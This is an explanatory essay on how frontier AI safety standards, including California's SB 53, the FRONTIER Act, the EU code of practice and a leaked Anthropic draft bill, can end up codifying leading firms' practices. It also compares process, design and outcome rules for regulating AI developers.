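# Writing frontier AI safety standards that do not simply codify one firm's practices

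## What does it mean for a safety standard to codify one firm's practices?

A frontier AI safety standard states what developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, must do or achieve to keep those models from causing catastrophic harm, for example by helping with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Most rules that governments have written or proposed so far draw on procedures that a few leading companies first wrote for themselves. A standard codifies one firm's practices when it makes that firm's procedures the requirement for everyone, including firms that build their models differently or have just entered the market.

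The US Office of Management and Budget, which instructs federal agencies on standards, defines the term broadly. Its *Circular No. A-119, Revised* includes rules for products, production methods and "related management systems practices", so a document about how a company manages risk can be a standard. The International Trade Administration, the US export agency, distinguishes standards, "with which compliance is voluntary", from the technical regulations that governments impose. Companies have to follow a standard only if a law or contract requires it.

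"Best practice" is a looser idea, and its meaning depends on whose opinion counts. Outside experts drafted the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its glossary defines best practice as whatever the providers of the most capable models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time, so the firms the code covers decide what the term means. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology beyond best practice. The Future Society (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, argues that the second term adds something only if the providers' own acceptance is not enough and a wider group of experts must validate a practice, for example through peer review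 or independent reproduction.

A frontier safety framework is a company's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework names capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests its models against these thresholds and promises stronger security and tighter controls on use as a model approaches one. Many frameworks also state when the company would stop developing or deploying a model. The frameworks differ, so anyone who writes "industry practice" into a rule is choosing among them. For example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others,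 and Nvidia and Cohere give more weight to risks in particular domains.

### From company practice to binding rule

A legislature codifies a firm's practices most directly by copying them into a statute. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and METR prints passages of the law beside the company policies they resemble. A company can then reuse the statute's language in its own legislative proposal. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report that the language of a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 mirrored California's.

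A legislature or agency can also cite a standard that contains the practice. OMB's definition of "use" covers including a standard in a regulation in whole, in part or by reference. A regulation that includes a standard by reference may contain little more than its title and date, while the substance is in a document that a private body wrote. A firm that gets its method into the standard then also gets it into the law, even though no official drafted the words. Commenters disagreed about access when OMB (2016) consulted on the circular. Some wanted every standard that a regulation cites to be free online, while others defended the existing rules. A regulation may also go on citing an old version after practice has changed, so OMB tells agencies to update their references in good time.

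With a safe harbour, by contrast, the regulator leaves the general duty in place and treats anyone who follows a named method as having met it. The EU's code comes close to this. The European Commission presents the code's transparency and copyright chapters as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but Samwald and colleagues state in the code's objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Even so, an optional method can become almost compulsory when the alternative is to persuade a regulator from scratch, and small firms with few lawyers are the least likely to try.

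Finally, courts and auditors can treat a practice as the measure of reasonable care. When someone harmed by an AI system sues the developer for negligence, the court must decide what a careful developer would have done. American courts draw on statutes, expert opinion and precedent, as an analysis in Lawfare explains, and they generally count a failure to follow the industry's safety standards against a defendant. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights predicts that courts will base the benchmark for AI on a mix of sources, including voluntary frameworks and companies' internal policies.

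One firm's practice can weigh heavily in such a case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. The extract in Whitney's *Economics 319* shows that only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios at the time; the other owners relied on whatever the crew had brought aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure", since a whole trade may lag behind. His reasons were that a radio cost little, worked reasonably well and gave the tow great protection, and they would have applied to any device that did the same job. The ruling is therefore not a licence to copy whichever firm is ahead.

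Auditors can also turn established developers' practices into the standard, with less argument. If a rule requires "adequate" safeguards without defining the word, an auditor will probably compare a newcomer with the best-known developers, because there is little else to compare it with.

### Why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Assessing one model for dangerous capabilities takes roughly the same work whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If that work costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue for an established firm with revenue of $10 billion and 20% for an entrant with revenue of $50 million. A rule requiring such assessments may still be worth having. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that America's requirement to prove a drug safe and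 effective may well benefit patients, but that large companies bear the expense far better than small innovators do. He makes a similar point about the bank-safety rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the business.

Some economists go further and argue that industries seek out such rules. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political power will usually prefer a barrier against newcomers to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. He cited the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served a single railway station, and half that on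 a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where the roads were better, as one would expect of a rule meant to protect roads. They were also looser where rail hauls were long and trucks threatened the railways less, so the limits reflected both the public purpose and the railways' interests.

When a rule is bent toward the interests of the industry it governs, people now call it regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his original article. A largely admiring critic in ProMarket thinks Stigler's famous line overclaims. Even on Stigler's own evidence, the biggest firms don't always benefit most. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the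 largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones, in which the dominant firm can take a step that raises everyone's costs. The small firms then face a higher cost for each further unit, so they produce less and the market price rises. The step is profitable for the dominant firm if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to the dominant firm's costs and $4 to its rivals', and the price rises by $2. The dominant firm then earns an extra dollar on every unit without selling any more. No rival has to go out of business, and the dominant firm need not sell at a loss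 first, as it would in a price war. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

The result depends on how buyers respond to price. If they would all leave at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the leader simply loses money. The model also works mainly through the cost of each additional unit, whereas a safety assessment is closer to a fixed cost, which affects who enters a market more than it affects the prices firms charge. Salop and Scheffman do allow for this effect, since a large enough rise in average cost makes some small firms leave and keeps others from entering. Hviid and Olczak later extended the argument directly to fixed costs in *Raising rivals fixed costs*.

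Leading AI firms have asked for regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Two months later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that the big American labs issuing warnings also face a commercial threat from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It is fair to suspect a commercial motive, but the leading firms do not all want the same rules. Anthropic disagreed with other large firms over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. A rule can also raise rivals'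 costs without its sponsors intending it, so it is better to examine a rule's wording than its sponsors' motives.

### Too narrow, or too weak

Take an invented clause:

> A developer shall screen every user request with a separate classifier before its model responds.

A safety standard can codify one firm's practices by requiring that firm's method where another would work as well. Suppose a clause requires developers to screen requests with a classifier, a second, smaller model that flags dangerous ones, as the market leader does. A rival has instead removed the dangerous material from its training data, so its model cannot help anyone build a weapon. If the rival's model really is as safe, the clause makes the rival pay for a classifier that adds no protection. The developer of an open-weight model cannot comply, since people run the model on their own machines and their requests never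 reach the developer.

Now take a different one:

> A developer shall test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, by a method of its choice.

This excludes no firm. The leader already tests its models, so it doesn't have to change anything, and a competitor with a much poorer test also complies. Neither has to act on bad results. A firm that was considering more demanding tests, or tests earlier in training, may decide that the legal minimum is enough, and the leader's current practices then become the most that firms do.

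METR's comparison suggests how low that ceiling could be. Of the nine elements METR found in company frameworks, only three appear in all twelve frameworks: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eight companies set conditions for halting development. Seven commit to testing that draws out a model's full capabilities, because a test that doesn't can make a dangerous model look harmless. A law that required only what all twelve companies had already promised would omit both the halting conditions and this kind of testing.

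The same clause can fail in both ways. The one about classifiers does not state how good the classifier must be, so a screen that misses half of all dangerous requests would satisfy it. Replacing the named method with "appropriate safeguards" would allow other methods, but the rule may then require very little. Under the EU code's glossary, a measure can be "appropriate" if it follows best practice, meaning what providers already accept, although Samwald and colleagues add in a recital that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art.

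### The case for copying

Rule-makers have good reasons to start from the leading firm's practices. The leading developers often know most about the risks, since they have the models, the staff and the records of attempted misuse. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that society relies heavily on them to discover and understand those risks. He finds this disturbing and wants government bodies or neutral experts to take over much of the work, but until they do, a rule-maker who ignores company practice discards much of the available evidence. A safeguard that has been tested by real users and attackers is also more likely to work than one that a committee has only imagined.

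A shared method is also easier to audit, because an inspector who knows one procedure can check ten firms against it and compare the results. If each firm used its own procedure, the inspector would need expertise in all ten, and each firm would argue that its own was good enough. Entrants can benefit from a shared method too. With a named method, a small firm knows exactly what to do, whereas it would need consultants to interpret an open-ended duty. Under OMB's circular, agencies choosing a standard should consider both sides of this, including how widely firms already use the standard, whether small and medium-sized firms can comply with it, and whether it sets performance criteria rather than design criteria.

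All of these arguments are compatible with the law allowing methods other than the copied one. OMB recommends that agencies consider accepting other suitable standards as alternative means of compliance when they build a voluntary standard into a regulation. Samwald and colleagues similarly write in a recital that a provider's method deserves recognition, and perhaps wider adoption, if the provider can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means". But the method must also "achieve greater efficiency", so the recital doesn't cover one that is equally safe but no more efficient.

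Under a simpler test, a rule is open if different methods can satisfy it, and allowing those methods does not weaken the rule if residual risk, the risk that remains after a developer's safeguards are in place, is no higher as a result. The baseline for this comparison has to be the level of protection the rule-maker wants, which may be stricter than anything the leader now achieves. Using the leader's current performance as the baseline would only prevent backsliding.

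Adding "or use another safeguard that it shows to leave no greater risk" brings the classifier clause closer to passing. The developer that cleaned its training data can then comply, but only if it has the evidence. The amended clause still doesn't state how many dangerous requests the classifier may let through. Until it does, "no greater risk" means no greater than the risk from whatever requests the leader's classifier misses.

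## How do leading AI firms' own practices end up in law?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish its own framework. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, assess its models against them, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. Nobody could enforce these commitments, but legislators now had a list of duties that the main companies had already accepted.

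Companies wrote only part of the list themselves. At the White House in July 2023, before any of them had a framework, seven companies accepted a commitment to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Companies later agreed to the same words in Seoul, and the phrase "unreleased model weights" is now in California law.

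### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislators first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill. One of its objections, according to the passage quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, was to the state "deciding what measures companies should take to prevent catastrophes" while developers were still working out best practice. It preferred to hold companies responsible for catastrophes that actually happened. In a December 2026 post, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had drafted several alternative structures for the bill, written most of the letter to the legislature and telephoned the governor.

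A year later, Anthropic wanted its practices in law. Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard that, as the news article *In 10 years, all bets are off* paraphrased it, "would codify existing practices at major AI companies". He argued that the companies disclosed their safety testing voluntarily and might lose the incentive to do so as models became more complex. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's second attempt, it wrote that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". That is a respectable reason for a law, since a promise that a company can withdraw offers little lasting protection, but it also concedes that the law would require little new of Anthropic.

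Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of weights and internal governance. The first matter is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Under the statute, the developer judges what the industry's consensus is. No state agency approves the framework, but the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that fails to publish or follow one. The clause therefore poses little risk to a newcomer with unusual methods or to an established firm with poor ones.

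Making a company's promises enforceable also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complains that this framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally. He also objects that the third version of the policy drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), reports that Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 did not prevent either change, because it requires a developer to have a framework and follow it, but the developer can still rewrite the commitments in it.

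New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced much of its text with language close to that of California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some of its terms are stricter than California's. For example, a developer has 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. According to 凤凰网, Amodei believes Anthropic played a key role in the Illinois law and calls it the strongest such law in the country. He also says the company pressed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

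This complicates the worry that a leading firm's practices limit what the law will require, because here the firm wanted stronger rules than those in the law that had formalised its practices. In October 2026 Amodei wrote, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, that Anthropic had also argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor". This is his own account of a negotiation with many parties, but it is consistent with The Information's report that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over compulsory evaluations in Massachusetts.

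### The federal bill

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Congress has not passed it. Like California's SB 53, section 4(a) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and it lists nine matters in nearly the same order. The bill also defines catastrophic risk with California's numbers: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

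The copying may even have left a dangling reference in the federal list. California's list has an item on applying mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk once the developer has found it. The federal list has no such item, yet a later one calls for the developer to review the results of "such mitigation". The omission has little effect, since the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks.

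The table compares four common elements of company frameworks as they appear in California's law, the federal bill and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Element | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(a) | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The developer defines its own | The developer identifies the ones it uses | The developer defines risk tiers and justifies them |
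| Evaluation | Describe how it assesses models and uses third parties | Describe how it assesses models and uses third parties | Evaluate models, with outside evaluators in most cases |
| Weight security | Describe how it secures unreleased weights | Describe how it secures nonpublic weights | Set a security goal and meet it |
| Governance | Describe internal practices that ensure the framework is carried out | The same | Assign responsibility for risk at every level of the organisation |

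The American texts mostly require a developer to explain what it does. The EU code goes further by committing its signatories to particular actions, though they choose many of the values themselves.

Section 4(a) also requires a developer to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" for reducing risk. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "widely-accepted". So few companies train models of this size that four or five of them could make a practice widely accepted by adopting it, while a newcomer's method would be excluded simply for being new. Similarly, company auditors must work consistently with "generally accepted" auditing practices, and the rules for outside assessments must take account of "relevant approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods".

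Unlike California's law, though, the bill would have an official set minimum requirements for frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set them and would review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary could demand more than companies now do, or state that an unusual method qualifies. But nothing in section 4(a) would prevent the Under Secretary from writing the leading firm's procedure into a regulation binding on everyone. Much therefore depends on whom the Under Secretary consults.

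### Who was in the room in Brussels

The EU also had to decide how to consult when it drafted its code. The European Commission's AI Office ran the process from September 2024, with nearly a thousand participants and thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. The experts published three drafts for comment, then the final text in July 2025.

The participants did not have equal access. The companies whose models the code would cover attended separate workshops with the chairs. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that civil society organisations, publishers and small firms were largely limited to voting questions up or down on an online platform. Civil society groups also objected when the third draft moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list that developers could choose whether to consider.

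The workshops can be defended on the grounds that an evaluation that sounds sensible in a draft may be impossible to run on a real model, and the developers' engineers are the people most likely to know. But a company can also call a test impossible when it is only expensive, and someone without access to the model will find it hard to tell the difference. Giving independent evaluators as much time with the chairs would have helped with this problem.

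Companies complained as well. Meta, then a leading developer of open-weight models, refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Google signed but warned that the code might slow European development. It is hard to see why Meta, one of the largest developers, would have rejected the text if the big developers had simply dictated it. Their privileged access may still have softened particular provisions. Testing that would require comparing the successive drafts with what each company asked for at the time.

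Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which a company influences what policymakers treat as the problem. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management. The experts mostly feared that capture would leave AI unregulated, weakly regulated, or regulated in ways that served some goals at the expense of others.

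Each number is how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The researchers chose the 17 interviewees for their expertise, so the sample can't represent everyone in the field. The interviews also predate every law and bill described here. They are still useful as a list of channels to check, most of which can't be detected from a statute's wording. A company that persuades legislators to worry about biological weapons and not about, say, market concentration has influenced the law even if it drafts none of the text.

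### The leaked Anthropic draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, giving outsiders an unusually direct view of a company drafting legislation. The bill put the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June, into legislative language. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* had interpreted the June proposals as an attempt to set the terms of a debate that was moving fast without the company.

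*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page bill, last edited on 29 September, in which the word "Anthropic" never appears. The findings section is empty and the penalties are blank. Much of the rest is familiar, such as requirements that the biggest developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days. The draft would cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power needed to meet the threshold in California's SB 53.

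Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would assess each covered developer and its models every 180 days. The developer could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

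The government could then block the model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). States would lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights.

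The FRONTIER Act also has a 45-day order, but the government can impose it without going to court first. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can then demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can appeal to the courts. A dangerous model would be offline while the order was being contested, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would stay in use until a judge ruled.

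Safety advocates attacked the draft within days, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects their objections. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to be licensed, but the draft does not, and it would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noted that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model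 harder to stop than under existing law.

The most important objection about codifying one firm's practice is that Commerce could never make rules that set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Developers would choose and pay the evaluators, who would decide whether safeguards were good enough, probably by comparing them with those of the best-known developers. Because state laws would be overridden, only Congress could set a higher standard.

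Hashim, though critical of the draft, considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz likewise judged it stronger than the federal bill in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics at length, and Mowshowitz (2026) prints the reply with his own objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Congress should override state law only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that the company would revise its draft bill's wording so that states kept a role in, for example, setting standards for evaluators. He compared the procedure for blocking a model to the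 way American law handles urgent workplace dangers. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard it against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

Mowshowitz replied that under workplace law the government can obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks the model should be taken down before the dispute is argued, though he concedes that officials could abuse this power. Anthropic had reason to fear such abuse, since it was then fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply-chain risk. Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. If so, the court procedure reflects one firm's quarrel with one administration, which is a poor basis for a permanent rule, even if judicial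 review is a good idea for other reasons.

Anthropic's account of the document has changed. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the company's framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei's post of 7 December presented it as something less than a bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that, by his account, some congressional offices had asked for the text and his team went beyond the task he had intended. According to 凤凰网, he took responsibility for the team's errors in making the text look like a complete bill and writing the preemption clause too broadly. He said he had not read the document because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that if it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

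That may all be true, but it is not very reassuring. Congressional offices with few technical staff asked a company for statutory language and received 37 pages of it. Such a text can become the starting point for later drafts whether or not the company's chief executive has read it. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), pairs proposed principles for AI legislation with a list of steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. SB 53 came about in much the same way, with company practice preceding the proposal for a law.

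### What textual resemblance proves

When a statute repeats a company's policy, the resemblance doesn't show who wrote the wording first. The clause on unreleased weights was in a White House agreement before the companies had frameworks, though it looks like company practice. The idea of a framework came from METR, not from a company. Two texts can also be similar because both drew on a third. Cimino said that the blocking threshold in Anthropic's draft was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law", and the FRONTIER Act has the same numbers.

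A provision's resemblance to company practice is also not a very good guide to how harmful it is. The parts of the leaked draft that look most like the companies' frameworks, such as published safety plans, drew little of the criticism. The most contested clauses, which angered safety advocates, concerned courts, state powers and the absence of rulemaking. No company's safety framework contains anything like them, so a line-by-line comparison with Anthropic's policies would have missed them. The blocking threshold is a partial exception, because its text was borrowed and critics thought it too high.

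A borrowed clause therefore has to pass the same test as any other, on openness and on protection. Section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act does fairly well on openness. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the security item covers only "nonpublic" weights, so it does not by itself forbid a company to publish its weights. But the section provides little protection until the Under Secretary sets the minimum requirements. A developer could publish a threshold that no model would ever reach, and its description of that threshold would still be accurate and complete.

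## What is the difference between requiring a process and requiring an outcome?

A process requirement obliges a firm to plan, test, document or review, without setting the result. For example, Section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to write a framework and follow it. An outcome requirement sets the result, such as a limit on how much a model may help someone build a weapon, and lets the firm choose how to meet it.

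The contrast between process and outcome leaves out design standards, which require a particular technology or method. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish all three by the stage at which the regulator intervenes. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions affect the public. Process rules, which they call management-based, apply to the planning, design standards to the actions, and outcome rules to the effects.

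The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, added another distinction in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies rules first by whether they require a means or an end, and then by whether they address one component of a problem or the whole problem. American car-safety standards mostly address components. There are hundreds of them, and each deals with one contributor to road deaths, such as lighting, braking or stability. The fuel-economy rule addresses its whole problem by setting an average for a manufacturer's fleet and leaving the weight and engine size of each car to the manufacturer.

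In this scheme, process rules and design standards both specify means rather than outcomes. The label "performance-based" obscures this because people apply it to outcome rules and also to rules that only require a management system, a usage the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* criticizes. A sponsor can therefore call a bill performance-based even if it doesn't require any level of performance.

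### One duty, written four ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The clauses below and the figure of 1 in 1,000 are invented.

| Type of rule | The duty written that way |
|---|---|
| Design standard (means, one component) | A developer shall screen every request with a separate classifier and block those that seek help with a biological weapon. |
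| Process (means, whole risk) | A developer shall assess how its model could help someone make a biological weapon, write a plan to reduce that risk, carry out the plan and review it every six months. |
| Component outcome | A released model shall give usable help on no more than 1 in 1,000 requests in the regulator's secret test of biological-weapons questions. |
| Whole outcome | A developer shall ensure that its model does not help anyone make a biological weapon. |

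The design clause takes the most knowledge to write. The legislature has to know that classifiers work, that they suit every developer's models and that nothing better will replace them soon. An inspector needs little expertise, because it is easy to see whether a classifier is running. An entrant knows exactly what to build or buy, but has to pay for it even if its model is already harmless. The easiest way to evade the clause is to install a classifier and set it to flag almost nothing.

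*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop at which regulators and researchers compared these types of rule. According to the paper, design standards might be preferable where the danger is great and the existing technology has a good record. But several participants warned that a detailed rule can be a "fig leaf", because perhaps nobody has examined how much safety the required device provides.

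The process clause relies mostly on the developer's knowledge. The regulator needs only a general idea of what a good assessment contains, which is attractive when developers understand their models far better than officials do. But an inspector still has to judge whether the plan has missed anything, and that takes nearly as much expertise as writing it. A new entrant may also have to hire people to analyse risks and run the management system, a burden that the National Academies expect to fall especially on smaller firms.

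A developer can evade the process clause by leaving a danger out of its plan, and the expertise that helps it discover hidden dangers also helps it conceal them. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would not have found on their own, particularly if the hazard is expensive to fix.

Under the component-outcome clause, the regulator has to know which questions matter and how a model's score relates to the chance of an attack, just as whoever sets a pollution limit has to know how emissions affect health. The inspector only has to run the test and read the score. An entrant may use any method it likes, but must pay for the search until it finds one that passes. The obvious way to evade the test is to train the model to refuse the test's questions and not much else, so the clause makes the test secret. A pass can also go out of date, for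 example when someone retrains the model after release. The workshop gave the similar example of a building whose fire protection suited its original use but doesn't suit its present one.

Under the whole-outcome clause, the regulator needs to know almost nothing in advance, but the developer has to foresee every way harm could occur. American workplace law imposes this kind of duty on employers, who must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Such duties can change behaviour without detailed instructions. In the National Academies' example, maintenance staff put out wet-floor signs because somebody would be liable for a fall.

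An outcome requirement for biological weapons would give an inspector nothing to check until after an attack. It also costs an entrant little in advance, and a reckless firm can gamble that no attack will happen. A firm with $20 million in assets cannot pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe, so bankruptcy limits its loss to $20 million. An established firm has far more to lose. The requirement may therefore favour entrants, but partly by letting them take risks at the public's expense.

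### How a process rule turns into a design standard

Process rules vary greatly in how much they specify. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to make "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight kinds of instructions that a plant must write, from initial start-up to equipment inspections, and requires refresher training for workers at least every three years. Coglianese and Lazer argue that inspectors can't enforce a vague rule consistently, and that some may interpret it in the firm's favour. They also argue that a very detailed rule prevents firms from adapting their practices to their own circumstances, even though the reason for choosing a process rule was to let them do so.

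Regulators often compromise by pairing a binding general rule with optional detailed guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for fish processors. Its guidance describes the kind of safety plan it would probably accept, and a processor may use other controls if it establishes scientifically that they provide "an equivalent level of assurance of safety". Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms can come to treat such guidance as binding and so lose the flexibility the law gives them.

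The same thing could happen to the invented process clause. Suppose the leading developer assesses its models with a laboratory trial in which some novices have the model's help and others don't, and the regulator therefore announces that it will accept assessments based on such a trial. An entrant that has removed dangerous biology from its training data may have different evidence, such as tests of what the model knows. It would have to run the trial anyway or persuade officials that its own evidence is as good. If officials accept only the trial in practice, the process rule becomes a design standard for assessments.

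Even without guidance, a process rule limits firms' choices. Firms can choose their own safeguards, but the National Academies observe that these rules "literally tell firms how to manage themselves" and do not let them substitute another type of action. An entrant with no written plan would violate a rule that requires one, even if its model were safer than anyone else's.

Outcome rules can also narrow a firm's choices. Regulators sometimes write a performance specification that only one machine design could meet, or insist on a particular method of predicting performance. Coglianese and colleagues compare two possible rules about plants beside a railway. One requires the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and the other requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. The three-foot rule is easier to obey and enforce, but it gives the railway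 less choice and protects the public only if three feet is the right distance.

### Why a developer might prefer not to look

A process rule can require a firm to make a plan, to carry out whatever plan it makes, or both. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's response as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost of *C*. After studying the problem, it decides whether to carry out the plan, for a payoff of *M*, which is negative if the safety measures cost the firm more than they bring in. The firm expects a penalty of *P₁* for failing to plan and *P₂* for planning but not carrying out its plan.

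The firm carries out the plan if *M* is greater than −*P₂*, meaning that any loss from carrying it out is smaller than the penalty for not doing so. It makes the plan if the payoff it expects from planning, minus *C*, is greater than −*P₁*. If safety measures pay for themselves but firms don't know it, the regulator only needs to enforce planning. If the measures lose money and planning isn't worth its cost to the firm, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common case, the regulator has to enforce both stages.

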